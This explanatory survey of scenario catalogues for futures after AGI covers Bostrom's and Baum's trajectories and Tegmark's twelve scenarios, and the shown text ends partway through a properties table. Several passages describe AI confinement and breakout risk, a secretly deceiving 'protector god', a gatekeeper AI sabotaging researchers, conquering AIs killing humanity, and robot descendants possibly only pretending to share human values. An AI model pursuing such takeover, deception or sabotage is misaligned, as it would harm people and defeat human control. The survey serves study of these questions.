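# Scenario catalogues for the world after human-level AI

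## Scenarios, forecasts and the ways a catalogue is built

A scenario catalogue is a set of descriptions of possible futures, meant to cover the whole range of them or at least the important part. Philosophers, physicists, computer scientists and forum writers have made catalogues for the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as humans. Many of their scenarios extend to superintelligence, which is general intelligence far beyond the human level. The physicist Max Tegmark has twelve scenarios, other authors have five, and one list has more than sixty. In some of these futures humans stay in charge, in others AI systems rule or replace them, and in a few nobody ever builds AGI. The scenarios in a catalogue usually differ along a few axes, which are questions such as who is in control, whether humans survive and whether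 anyone is conscious.

People do not agree on what AGI is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions, ranging from systems that do most economically valuable work to systems that change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. (Language models drafted most of the report's text and the researchers checked it.) The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the report cites, the median date for an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while for the full automation of labour it was 2116. The definition also affects which scenarios go into a catalogue. An author who thinks of AGI as very cheap office labour will list different futures from one who thinks of it as an agent with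 its own goals.

### Scenario and forecast

The word "scenario" has also caused confusion. Spaniol (2018), in *Defining scenario*, describes a field that openly admits this confusion, and traces the complaint back to 1991. Climate research has a usable definition. *Definitions and Role of Scenarios*, from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines a scenario as a plausible, internally consistent description of a possible future state of the world. A forecast adds a claim about likelihood. According to the IPCC, a projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely". The IPCC (2007) later included this difference in its definition, which describes scenarios as alternative images "without ascribed likelihoods".

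The same set of futures can be used as scenarios or as forecasts. In *Five Worlds of AI*, the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak sketched five futures and declined to give any of them a probability. Forecasters on the public site Metaculus did so in response to the question *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024). At one point, the combined estimate of 245 people was 29.9% for "Futurama" (AI remains a tool and does mostly good), 26.3% for "AI-Dystopia" (similar technology, much worse society) and 18.3% for "Singularia" (superhuman AIs look after everyone).

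There are decent reasons to leave probabilities out of a scenario catalogue. One is that they may be unobtainable when a decision cannot wait. The IPCC's special report on emissions scenarios calls accurate prediction of future emissions "virtually impossible" because they depend on population, economic growth and technology all at once. Near-term policy nonetheless has effects that last for generations, so policymakers need some picture of the range. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about defence planners, who prepare for a crisis over Taiwan even though they disagree about its odds. These planners look for contingencies that are plausible, would matter a great deal and take preparation. Another reason is that a probability alone can be unhelpful. An official who hears that an event has a 20 percent chance still does not know whether a given policy would change that chance.

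A catalogue without probabilities can still support conditional advice, which readers can accept without judging which scenario is more likely. Aaronson and Barak give such advice on regulation. They want antitrust and open-science rules if AI stays a tool and the main danger is that a few firms or governments end up with all the power. If almost anyone with a few billion dollars could build an agent that destroys the world, they think ordinary regulation would delay disaster by a few years at best.

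Scenarios without probabilities are of limited use to anyone who has to act on them. Antitrust enforcement and a worldwide halt to AI development compete for the same political effort, and a government choosing between them needs at least a rough idea of which scenario is more likely. Aaronson and Barak concede that the practical impact of regulation depends in large part on which scenarios people consider most likely.

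### Four ways of building a catalogue

Futures researchers have many techniques for producing scenarios. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) reported that no catalogue of these techniques had been published, and offered a start on one. Four approaches account for most of what follows.

The simplest way to build a catalogue is to list futures until no new ones come to mind. *60+ Possible Futures*, a post on the forum LessWrong, grew this way as readers sent in additions. The author adds a scenario if they give it at least a 0.01% chance and it does not substantially overlap with an existing entry. Both conditions require judgment. For example, when a reader proposed an AI that discovers exotic physics and leaves humanity alone, the author first thought this too close to an entry about an AI that departs for a distant galaxy, but later gave it its own entry.

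A catalogue built as a tree starts from a yes-or-no question, and each answer leads either to a scenario or to another question. Aaronson and Barak reach five worlds this way. They first ask whether AI progress fizzles out. If it does not, they ask whether civilisation recognisably continues and then, whatever the answer, whether things go well or badly for humans.

An author can also list every combination of several variables and remove the inconsistent ones. Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, imagined Earth a thousand years from now to guide the search for traces of technology that astronomers might find around other stars. They gave the economy two values (scarcity or none), politics four (rule by one, by few, by all or by none) and society two (hierarchical or distributed), which makes a grid of sixteen combinations. After removing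 the inconsistent ones, adding a second grid for technology and merging similar cases, they had ten scenarios.

Finally, an author can start from what others have already written and group similar items together. The headings come last, and they depend on what the literature discusses and which part of it the author knows. Avin (2024) takes this approach in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, though he groups methods for thinking about AI futures rather than the futures themselves. He warns that his examples come heavily from his own region, language and discipline. The same warning would apply to most groupings of this kind.

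### Two tests that most catalogues fail

A good classification covers every case and puts each under only one heading. Aaronson and Barak took their format from one that comes close. In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds that differ in how hard certain computational problems are. His worlds correspond to mutually exclusive mathematical conjectures, so we have always lived in one of them and don't yet know which. The future of AI has no such structure. Aaronson and Barak say that they do not try to be exhaustive, that the real outcome may be a mixture, and that humanity could move from one world to another over time.

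Scenarios often overlap because their categories depend on value judgments. Aaronson and Barak note that the future some people call AI-Dystopia might be Futurama to others. In the comments under their essay, John Preskill asked where a world in which everyone becomes a cyborg would fit, and Aaronson answered that it probably belongs under Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one regards life as a cyborg as heaven, hell or neither. The overlap is plainer in long lists. A single future could easily fit two entries in *60+ Possible Futures*, one in which an AI spreads the values of 2027 across the universe, to humanity's later regret, and another in which an AI spreads American values across it.

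The other test is harder, because nobody can check a catalogue against futures that nobody has thought of. The IPCC cites the term "completeness uncertainties" for all omissions due to lack of knowledge, and treats them as impossible to measure or remove. Crossing variables helps less than it seems to, because the resulting grid contains every combination of the variables its author chose but leaves out all others. Haqq-Misra and colleagues excluded human extinction from the start because they wanted civilisations that were still running. That is sensible for their purpose, but the same exclusion in a catalogue of AI futures would remove a large part of what people worry about.

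A set of scenarios can cover every possible future without overlap and still be uninformative, as with "some humans are alive in the year 3000" and "no humans are alive in the year 3000". Once an author adds enough detail to make a scenario worth reading, gaps and overlaps appear. A commenter on *Five Worlds of AI by Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak*, a LessWrong page about the pair's essay, objected to how they handled this problem. The commenter argued that they name each category after its most typical member and choose members that lie far apart, and that this misleads readers about the categories.

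How much it matters if scenarios overlap or leave gaps depends on how the catalogue is used. The Metaculus question needs options that don't overlap and that cover every outcome, because its percentages have to add up to 100 and somebody has to decide in 2050 which option came true. A reader who only wants ideas about what to aim for can tolerate a few duplicates.

### End states, transitions and wishes

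Some of the overlap arises simply because catalogues mix end states with transitions. An end state is a lasting arrangement of the world, and a transition is the period between today and an end state. The IPCC's definition of a scenario covers both, first as a description of a future state of the world and then as an image of how the future can unfold. In *60+ Possible Futures*, "Human retirement" is an end state, in which AGI does all the economic work and people live at leisure on a fair share of the proceeds. "Slow take-off AI", in the same group, is a transition, in which AGI arrives over decades and humanity has time to adapt. A slow take-off could end in human retirement. Some lists include only one of the two kinds. *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* collects only changes that might come before advanced AGI, on the grounds that almost everyone expects the world to be importantly different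 by then. It includes a button that generates a random future from probabilities the reader sets.

Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sort scenarios by the user's question: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a given target. Goeminne and Mutombo, in *The field of scenarios*, match these questions to probable, possible and preferable futures. A catalogue describes possible futures, but authors and readers often treat its entries as probable or preferable too. *60+ Possible Futures* openly does both, offering its list as a prompt for distributing one's probabilities across futures and as a menu of futures to bring about.

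Both uses are legitimate if the reader knows which one is meant, but the scenarios' names make that difficult. A forecaster who puts 26% on "AI-Dystopia" has estimated how likely a certain kind of society is and also agreed that it is bad. When forecasters disagree, their probabilities don't show how much of the disagreement is about likelihood and how much is about whether the society is bad. The IPCC calls its emissions scenarios descriptive and says nobody should read them as desirable or undesirable, but it grants that no scenario is free of values.

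### Where the scenarios come from

Every method of imagining futures for a catalogue has blind spots. Avin sorts the methods under five headings: fiction, studies within a single discipline, group-based work, extrapolation from data, and interactive exercises.

Fiction is the best-known source of scenarios, and Avin thinks there is too much of it. Its writers have to entertain, which pulls them towards extremes, and they have to give the AI a body, especially on screen. Robots and androids therefore crowd out networks, swarms and plain algorithms. A few popular works get most of the attention, and hardly anyone holds novelists to account for misleading depictions of the future. Sarma and colleagues are more favourable, crediting fiction with exploring cyberspace, ubiquitous social media and the attention economy before any of them existed. They think it is especially useful for sharp breaks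 from trend. Their examples are genuine, but they were chosen in hindsight, and nobody has compared them with the predictions that failed.

Studies within one discipline have supplied many of the scenarios in the catalogues. Avin places Tegmark in this category among the mathematicians and physicists, Robin Hanson among the economists and Nick Bostrom among the philosophers. Hanson's *The Age of Em*, about a world of uploaded human minds, is an entry in *60+ Possible Futures* under its own title. Such work goes deep, and the researchers have reputations to protect. Avin finds that its predictions still tend to fare poorly. Its results are also hard to combine, since an economist may work out wages in great detail and leave open who controls the machines.

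Group-based work is meant to correct for this. It includes expert surveys, opinion polls, interdisciplinary studies and formal evidence reviews. Surveys show what people believe but not why, and every respondent may be wrong in the same direction. Interdisciplinary groups see more of the problem but risk groupthink and a bias towards conservative views. When governments gather expert evidence, they tend to avoid the most uncertain or disputed questions, and nearly every question in this field is uncertain or disputed. Avin suspects that the questions governments avoid may be the ones that most need attention.

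Extrapolation from data has the firmest basis, because few people dispute measurements of past performance or computing power. It works badly where progress is uneven or feeds back on itself. It also provides very little information for a catalogue about who ends up in charge.

Interactive exercises include public workshops, video games and role-play in which participants act as governments or companies. They let people with different knowledge work through a future together, but they take a lot of time and need skilled facilitators, and their quality depends on the participants. Avin knew of no participatory workshops on long-term AI and saw an unmet need for realistic role-play, which led to the development of the game *Intelligence Rising*. Others have since run exercises on AGI itself. In 2024 wargames described by Sarma and colleagues, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly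 with how they defined AGI and how soon they expected it.

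## Bostrom and Baum: futures sorted by the path of civilisation

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) draws four families of scenarios as lines on a graph. Time runs along the bottom, technological development runs up the side, and a horizontal band marks the human condition. Our civilisation's line starts inside the band and can then drop below it (extinction), swing up and down within it (recurrent collapse), level off (plateau) or climb above it (posthumanity).

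Bostrom put technology on the vertical axis because he thinks it accounts for most differences between our lives and those of hunter-gatherers. He defines it broadly enough to include language and double-entry bookkeeping. He also proposes a Technological Completion Conjecture: if research and development never effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compares research to pouring sand into a box. Where you pour decides which corner fills first, but if you keep pouring, the whole box fills. He grants that the conjecture could fail, for example if some capability is physically possible but too difficult ever to reach. If it holds, today's research priorities affect the order in which capabilities arrive but not the final set. Neither the conjecture nor the graph covers how people use those capabilities.

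### Extinction, collapse and plateau

Bostrom's extinction family contains only futures in which humanity dies out within roughly 100,000 years "without any meaningful replacement or continuation". A future in which humanity turns into something else belongs under posthumanity. A future in which an AI kills everyone and then builds a thriving civilisation of its own is hard to classify, because the answer depends on whether the AI counts as a meaningful replacement.

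The estimates Bostrom collects put the risk to humanity's survival high. The philosopher John Leslie gave humanity a 30% chance of not surviving the next five centuries, and the astronomer Martin Rees put the odds of surviving the twenty-first century at no better than 50%. Bostrom suspects a publication bias, since people who find the threats severe are more likely to write books about them. He counts only about three serious books and one major paper (his own), so that bias could explain much of the agreement.

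Human extinction may not be the end of civilisation on Earth. *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, considers what would follow if humans died out but most other mammals survived. It puts the chance at more than 50% that another species would develop higher intelligence, cumulative culture and technology before the planet became uninhabitable.

Recurrent collapse means an endless cycle of global collapse and rebuilding. Every collapse in the historical record was local, and other advanced societies carried on. After a global collapse, the survivors might never rebuild, though Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible case. If they rebuilt and avoided another collapse, their future would belong to a different family. An endless cycle would need an odd cause, one that brings down every advanced civilisation, including those that see the danger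 and try to counter it, but is never strong enough to kill off the species.

Others are less confident that survivors would rebuild. *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022), a paper on the search for alien technology, says a catastrophe could conceivably destroy so much of civilisation's infrastructure, knowledge and resources that large-scale technology never returned. It also notes that human societies have often become less technological for a while until circumstances improved, and treats this as a healthy response to catastrophe, so a dip in Bostrom's line is not always a disaster.

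Celia Blanco led a 2026 follow-up in which she, Haqq-Misra and colleagues simulated a thousand years of collapse and recovery in each of the ten futures. Each year, technology grows and the stock of resources shrinks by fixed amounts. When the stock runs out, or a random disaster strikes, the civilisation loses part of its technology, lies dormant for a time and restarts with a fraction of its original resources. With the baseline values, resources in the "Ouroboros" scenario run out after about 615 years. Civilisation restarts after a 70-year pause, and resources run out again after another 215 years. Across the ten scenarios, civilisation is active between 38% and 100% of the time.

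The researchers acknowledge that these figures follow from assumed parameters. The equations also make the cycle inescapable, because even disasters labelled "existential" always end in recovery and more advanced technology never reduces resource use or the risk of disaster. The simulation therefore illustrates what recurrent collapse might look like, but it cannot show whether the pattern would last.

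The plateau family has two versions. In one, the human condition stays close to what it is now. Bostrom finds this implausible because it requires long-running trends to stop now. If the economy kept growing at the pace of the last half-century, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost fifty times richer by 2100. In the other version, technology advances well beyond today's level but levels off before it transforms human life.

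Bostrom considers three explanations for such a stop. Physical law could forbid further progress, but he sees no sign that it does. Further progress could be too difficult, but needing many feasible steps would only delay it, and a barrier would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI. Or humanity could choose to stop, but every country and underground movement would have to comply for tens of thousands of years. The choice would also have to be enforced without tools such as mind control, which could themselves transform the human condition.

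### What counts as posthuman

Bostrom calls a condition posthuman if it has at least one of these features:

- a population of more than one trillion persons
- a life expectancy of more than 500 years
- a large share of people whose cognitive abilities exceed today's human maximum by more than two standard deviations
- near-complete control over sensory input, for most people most of the time
- psychological suffering becoming rare among humans
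- any change as large or as profound as one of these

He admits that the definition is vague and arbitrary. Economic or technological change could satisfy it without anyone altering human biology. The line can leave the band slowly or abruptly, and people call the abrupt version the singularity.

Bostrom's main example of an abrupt exit is uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer. Engineers would scan a brain in fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons from the scan and run the result as software. Copying an upload might take minutes or hours, so the population could explode as long as there was hardware to run it. Every copy would start with the skills of the original, and faster hardware would make the uploads think faster. The argument requires only more and faster minds of a kind that already exists, so it doesn't depend on the harder question of whether a machine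 can keep making itself smarter. Bostrom accepts the sceptics' point that the easiest improvements come first, so such a machine's intelligence would explode only if it grew faster than the difficulty of the next improvement.

Under the last item on the list, any sufficiently profound change counts as posthuman, so the band for the human condition is narrow and a civilisation can leave it in many ways. The middle families are improbable partly because of where Bostrom drew the lines.

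### Why the middle families fade

The longer the period, the more likely it is that humanity has died out or has at some point become posthuman, because there are more chances for either to happen. Recurrent collapse and plateau become less likely, because both require humanity to avoid extinction and posthumanity throughout.

As an invented example, suppose a civilisation in the band has a 1% chance per century of leaving it for good, in either direction. The probability that it is still there after n centuries is 0.99 to the power n, which is about 90% after ten centuries and 0.7% after 500. A smaller chance only delays the result. At 0.1% per century, the probability is about 61% after 500 centuries and falls to 0.7% after 5,000.

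Bostrom states that the pattern breaks with probability one unless the chance of a breakout converges to zero fast enough. It does so if the chances for all future centuries add up to a finite number, in which case some civilisations never leave, provided no single chance is 100%. If the sum is infinite, every such civilisation eventually leaves. The table adds two cases in which the chance shrinks.

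| Chance of leaving for good in each century | Still there after 10 centuries | After 500 | After 5,000 | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 90% | 0.7% | practically 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% every time | 99% | 61% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 1%, then 1/2 of 1%, then 1/3 of 1%, and so on | 97% | 93% | 91% | 0% |
| 1%, halving every century | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

In the third row every civilisation leaves eventually, but half of them would still be in the band after about 10<sup>30</sup> centuries. The universe is a little over 10<sup>8</sup> centuries old. The claim that a civilisation will leave "with probability one" can therefore be true and still be almost uninformative about any period that people care about.

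Bostrom describes one way the chance of leaving the plateau might shrink like this: a very stable political system, with far greater powers of surveillance and population control, that prefers the status quo. He therefore thinks the plateau is more likely to last than recurrent collapse, which is incompatible with that kind of stability. In a shorter essay, also called *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he discusses a singleton, a world in which one agent or body makes all the highest-level decisions. In the past, if one country stopped developing, others carried on until they could invade it or force it to reform. A singleton would have no outside competitor, and new technology might protect it from revolt. However, a world under that much control might already count as posthuman, in which case the plateau becomes less likely only because its best example is classified in another family.

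The illustration also assumed that civilisations leave the band "for good", but Bostrom acknowledges that a posthuman civilisation could fall back into the human condition. Suppose that nobody goes extinct, that civilisations in the band have a 1% chance per century of becoming posthuman, and that posthuman ones have a 0.1% chance per century of falling back. After 500 centuries about 9% are in the band, compared with 0.7% in the original illustration, and the share stays near 9% from then on. The band empties only if returns become rarer over time or extinction keeps removing civilisations.

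Bostrom thinks returns would probably become rarer once the most dangerous technologies have arrived and space colonies can sustain themselves. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* offers related reasons. Once all the major technologies exist, new inventions can no longer upset the existing order, and good AI forecasts would make powerful people less likely to lose their influence by mistake. These reasons to expect stability apply to a terrible posthuman world as much as to a good one.

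### Baum's four trajectories

Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) also sort futures by their path in *Long-term trajectories of human civilization*. They define a trajectory as the path civilisation takes over the entire time it could exist, and they describe four types. On a status quo trajectory, civilisation remains broadly as it is into the distant future. On a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events significantly harm it. On a technological transformation trajectory, radical breakthroughs put it on a fundamentally different course. On an astronomical trajectory, it expands beyond Earth into the accessible parts of the cosmos.

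Baum and his co-authors, like Bostrom, consider the status quo unlikely to last, but they put special weight on long-term astronomical processes. The Sun is slowly growing brighter, and Earth will probably remain habitable for only some hundreds of millions of years. A civilisation that never changes and never leaves Earth will end when the planet becomes uninhabitable. Baum's earlier paper *Is humanity doomed?* (2010) argued from the limits of habitable zones and the physical fate of the universe that humanity must take certain actions to sustain itself. The astronomical argument is firmer than Bostrom's because it doesn't rest on guesses about politics or invention, but the processes it describes are so slow that it is compatible with a status quo lasting ten million years.

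AGI counts as a technological transformation if it fundamentally changes civilisation's course, and superintelligence fits the definition more easily. The definition doesn't specify whether humans survive the change or who is in control afterwards. An AI that wiped out humanity would also be a catastrophe, and if its probes then settled other star systems, the trajectory would arguably be astronomical too, at least if the AI's civilisation counts as a continuation of ours. The headings overlap because a catastrophe is a kind of event, a breakthrough is a cause, and expansion into space is an outcome.

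### Spread into space

Baum and colleagues give expansion its own heading, which makes the spread of life into space an axis. Bostrom's four families have no such heading, and he mentions colonies mainly because a civilisation dispersed over several solar systems would be harder to destroy. Whether a civilisation expands into space is partly independent of his vertical axis. A population of long-lived uploads could stay on Earth, and people much like us could, at least in principle, settle Mars.

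In his shorter essay, Bostrom describes how expansion into space might work. A probe would travel to another planet, build a manufacturing base there and launch more probes, each of which would do the same. From outside, the result might look like a sphere of technology centred on Earth and growing at a significant fraction of the speed of light. The sphere could contain flourishing societies or machinery that experiences nothing, depending on how the expansion began and what shaped it later.

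Whether expansion is desirable depends on one's ethics. Baum and colleagues say that the case for trying to change civilisation's long-term trajectory rests on both empirical and ethical factors, and that such efforts are especially important under some ethical frameworks. A likely example is total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. According to *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Bostrom argued in 2003 that this view implies we should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. Space has room for vastly more lives than Earth, so total welfare could be far greater.

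That inference holds only if the extra lives are good on balance. A total utilitarian who expected most of them to be miserable would want to prevent the expansion. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today has little reason to mind either way, except that colonies might one day offer some safety. People who favour expansion can disagree about whose values should govern it, which has led to proposals to divide the cosmos among different values. Forethought raises the possibility that star systems will be much easier to defend than to attack. In that case, widespread settlement could make a concentration of power permanent.

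### Good and bad worlds under one heading

"Posthumanity" covers some of the best and worst worlds anyone has imagined. A trillion people could be thriving or enslaved. Near-complete control over sensory input could mean that people choose their own experiences or that somebody else chooses for them. Suffering could become rare because life is good or because a government drugs its citizens. Bostrom's graph would also show a line that keeps rising for the futures he explores in another essay, *The Future of Human Evolution*, in which evolution continues towards greater complexity while everything we value disappears.

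Bostrom assesses the value of these futures separately from the four families, using the concept of existential disaster: an event that destroys intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtails its potential for desirable development. Humans could go extinct without an existential disaster if new forms of intelligent life continued what we valued. A sufficiently horrible global tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential disaster even if humans survived.

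Another solution is to change what the vertical axis measures. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, plots the value of humanity at each moment against time. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future, and the area between two curves is the value of moving from one to the other. This separates the good posthuman worlds from the bad ones, but drawing the curve requires deciding what is valuable, whereas people with opposed values can agree on whether the population has passed a trillion.

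In *Radical Evolution*, the journalist Joel Garreau (2005) gave his scenarios names that express a value judgment. In Heaven, something far grander replaces humanity within two generations. In Hell, humanity ends in catastrophe within about 25 years. In Prevail, as Garreau describes it, the future is not predetermined, and people shape it through many setbacks and reversals. The names leave unclear which futures belong in which scenario. In *The Future of Humankind*, a review for Scientific American, Bostrom complained that Garreau had not delineated the scenarios carefully. The chapter on Hell, for instance, combines the computer scientist Bill Joy's fear for human survival with the bioethicist Leon Kass's concern for human dignity. Someone who shares Kass's concern could easily class humanity's replacement by something grander as Hell.

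Prevail does not fit a ranking by value. Thompson (2007), in *A Prophetic Seer Potentiating Us in the Present*, points out that Heaven and Hell both treat the future as predetermined, whereas in Prevail humans remain in control of technology. On the website for *Radical Evolution*, Garreau writes that our challenges are growing exponentially and that the question is whether our collective responses can start to rise as well. This describes a transition and leaves open where people would steer if they succeeded. Some might choose to become posthuman, while others might try to hold civilisation at a plateau.

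## Tegmark's twelve scenarios for the aftermath of AI

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) asks what future people would want after AGI. He thinks it is a mistake to treat the outcome as fixed, because the people who build AGI will have great influence over what happens. In one chapter, he therefore describes twelve ways the world might look during the next 10,000 years and invites readers to choose among them. He doesn't claim the list is complete, but he picked the scenarios to range from high technology to none and to include the main hopes and fears in the literature. His friends and colleagues did not agree on a favourite, and people who liked a scenario usually disliked something about it.

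Tegmark groups the scenarios by what happens to superintelligence. In five it exists alongside humans, in four something prevents it, in two it replaces humans, and in one humanity destroys itself first. Several continue the story that opens the book, in which the Omegas, a secretive team at a company, build an AI named Prometheus that improves itself until it is superintelligent.

### Superintelligence alongside humans

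In the **libertarian utopia**, many competing superintelligences share the Earth with humans, uploads and cyborgs (human-machine hybrids). The AIs have agreed to a system whose only rule is to protect private property, including that of humans. The AIs own huge zones of factories and computers. Some groups of humans have set up their own zones, where nobody may sell land to a non-human. Elsewhere, land is the only thing humans own that the AIs want, so most landowners sell a little of it for a permanent income.

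*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary for the Future of Life Institute, describes this world as one of peaceful coexistence. Tegmark says the scenario's main drawback is that this peace could coexist with a great deal of misery. Some people could live in squalor or indentured servitude, and someone could legally torture an uploaded copy of an enemy.

The **benevolent dictator** is a single superintelligence that runs the world for human benefit. Everyone wears a bracelet or implant that can monitor, sedate or kill them. The AI uses a subtle definition of human flourishing, so it doesn't simply put people on morphine. It divides the Earth into sectors devoted to knowledge, art, pleasure, wildlife, various religions and so on. Universal rules forbid violence, weapons and rival superintelligences, and each sector adds its own. People who break a local rule can accept the punishment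 or leave the sector forever, so two women who fell in love in a sector that punishes homosexuality would have to choose between going to prison and leaving.

Most people in this world find their lives fulfilling, but they have no say in how the AI runs it. Many also come to feel that their lives are pointless, because the AI has already made every discovery and will supply any improvement they ask for.

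The **protector god** also wants humans to be happy, but it works in secret. It might have given Hitler a fatal stroke in the 1930s, or it might prevent a nuclear war by what looks like luck. Its technology keeps it hidden, and many people doubt that it exists. It may hold back human technology to stay ahead. To keep its secret, it must allow some suffering it could prevent. Tegmark compares it to the British codebreakers of the Second World War, who acted on only some of the submarine attacks they knew about. He argues that people are happier overall if they feel free, but this will not satisfy anyone who wants to actually be free and would object to being deceived about it.

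In the **enslaved god** scenario, humans confine a superintelligence and use its inventions. The Omegas confine Prometheus by keeping it off the internet and running the software it writes inside a simulated computer. A speech transcription program, for example, can receive one audio file and return one text document, after which the Omegas erase its memory. They give up the computer games market because a game needs full access to the customer's machine. In general, Tegmark argues, the more people fear a breakout, the less of the AI's technology they can use.

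The main drawback is that the outcome depends on the people in charge. They could abolish disease and poverty, or make themselves gods and use everyone else as slaves and gladiators. The AI might also suffer.

The **zookeeper** is an all-powerful AI that keeps some humans for much the same reason that people keep pandas. A human zoo takes almost none of the AI's resources. The AI gives the inhabitants food, safety and enough variety to make them interesting to watch, but they lament their fate. The zoo is run for its visitors, so human life is less fulfilling than it could be. In another version, the AI's designers told it to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy. It does so with drugs and virtual reality in a large "happiness factory" and uses the rest of the universe for other things.

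Tegmark oddly lists the zookeeper scenario among those with "friendly AI", which he defines as a superintelligence whose goals are aligned with ours (excerpted in sive.rs' *Life 3.0*). An AI that keeps people as a curiosity doesn't meet that definition. The AI in the happiness factory meets it only if its designers' instruction captured everything humans want.

### Superintelligence prevented

The **egalitarian utopia** comes from *Manna*, a 2003 novel by Marshall Brain. Robots build whatever people ask for from free designs, recycle the materials and run on almost free energy. Society has abolished intellectual property and extends the same principle to houses, cars and clothes. Everyone receives a basic income, which stops hoarders from claiming too much land or too many goods. No superintelligence exists, and humans are in charge. Tegmark objects that the robots do nearly all the work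 and seem rather intelligent, yet people assume they feel nothing and deserve no rights.

A **gatekeeper** is a superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent another from being built, while interfering as little as possible. Tegmark credits the idea to his colleague Anthony Aguirre. The gatekeeper would begin by spreading ideas in favour of human self-determination. If researchers still tried to build a rival, it would discourage them, then distract them, and finally sabotage their work, perhaps by erasing their memories. Technology might stall forever as a result, which could trap humanity in the Solar System. The gatekeeper is also indifferent to everything else, so it would let humans torment each other or go extinct.

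In **1984**, a worldwide surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research. People watch each other under rules that nobody can change, with no dictator in charge, and this lets the system last for millennia. A former East German Stasi officer recalled that he could tap only forty phones at a time, but a modern state could record every call, email and card payment and use AI far below the human level to look for dissent. The inhabitants lose everything that superintelligence might have given them, though most don't know it, and those who dream of a freer society learn to stay silent.

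Tegmark believes that only a global totalitarian state could make people give up technology on a broad scale. Like Bostrom, he expects those who keep developing it to overpower those who stop, as Britain defeated China in the First Opium War with better weapons. This argument supports worldwide enforcement, but it doesn't show that a ban on only some AI research would need totalitarian enforcement. The comparison with weapons is also imperfect because a superintelligence, unlike a gun, might escape its owner's control. A government that believed this would have less reason to break the ban.

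**Reversion** returns humanity to early medieval technology. In Tegmark's version, the Omegas have taken over the world and promote the simple farming life of 1,500 years ago. An engineered pandemic then reduces the population to about 100 million, killing everyone who knows any science. Robots raze the cities, remove all traces of modern technology and then dismantle each other. A thermonuclear explosion destroys the last few robots along with Prometheus. Technology doesn't need to be banned afterwards because nobody remembers it. Humanity gains more than a thousand years without AI, but it has no defence against asteroids and will eventually either rediscover technology or die out.

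Reversion ends in a quiet rural world, but the transition kills roughly 99% of the people alive today. Somebody who ranked only the end states could place it above several scenarios in which nobody dies. Reversion also needs a superintelligence to carry it out, so it is a way of getting rid of superintelligence after one has been built.

### Humanity replaced or destroyed

In the **conquerors** scenario, one or more AIs kill all humans. They might consider us a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources, and our nuclear weapons could be reason enough. Tegmark expects them to use a method we wouldn't understand, just as elephants 100,000 years ago could hardly have guessed that humans would shoot them and carve their tusks into status symbols. Resistance would be hopeless because the AIs would be far more intelligent than us.

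Tegmark adds that after human extinction, the conquerors' own civilisation might be worthless. An AI's goal is independent of its intelligence. For example, chess programs that play to lose are about as clever as those that play to win. Bostrom's example is an AI that turns everything it can reach into paper clips. Tegmark also adapts a story by the roboticist Hans Moravec about a radio message from space that contains a self-improving AI. The AI covers the Solar System with factories and antennas just to rebroadcast the message, while the last humans die believing that it must be doing something magnificent.

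In the **descendants** scenario, humans accept their replacement by robots. Everyone receives a robot child who adopts their values and makes them feel loved. A global one-child policy phases humans out, although low birth rates might be enough without it. The last generations live so well that they consider themselves the luckiest in history. But they can't check what the robots will do after the last human dies. The robots might only be pretending to share human values, and might then start making paper clips.

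Tegmark says that, over billions of years, the descendants and conquerors scenarios differ only in how the last humans are treated. This is true only if the AIs behave the same way afterwards in both. If the robot children carry on their human parents' values, the two scenarios could differ as much as any two in the catalogue.

In the **self-destruction** scenario, humanity dies out before anyone builds a superintelligence. Tegmark's main example is nuclear war, which could start by accident. He doubts that the annual risk of this is as low as one in a thousand. Even at that rate, if the risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one accidental war within 10,000 years would be 1 − 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 99.995%. Smoke from cities burning in such a war could cool much of the world's best farmland by about 20°C for two summers, but Tegmark reports that most scientists expect some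 people to survive.

He therefore considers more thorough methods. Cobalt bombs could spread lethal radiation everywhere, and a designed virus could infect almost everyone before anyone noticed it. Two superpowers could also build swarms of tiny drones that kill anyone without the right electronic tag. If war broke out by accident, even remote tribes would die, because nobody would be wearing both sides' tags.

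### The properties of the twelve scenarios

The scenarios differ on six yes-or-no questions: whether superintelligence exists, whether humans exist, whether humans are in control, whether they are safe, whether they are happy, and whether consciousness exists. The answers below come from Tegmark's descriptions of the scenarios, not from the table of properties in his book, and several are judgement calls. "Mixed" means something is true only in part or only for some people. "Open" means the scenario could go either way.

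| Scenario | Superintelligence exists? | Humans exist? | In control? | Safe? | Happy? | Consciousness exists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Yes | Yes | No | No | Mixed | Yes |
| Benevolent dictator | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Mixed | Yes |
| Protector god | Yes | Yes | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Yes |
| Enslaved god | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open | Open | Yes |
| Zookeeper | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
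| Egalitarian utopia | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gatekeeper | Yes | Yes | Mixed | Open | Open | Yes |
| 1984 | No | Yes | Mixed | Mixed | Open | Yes |
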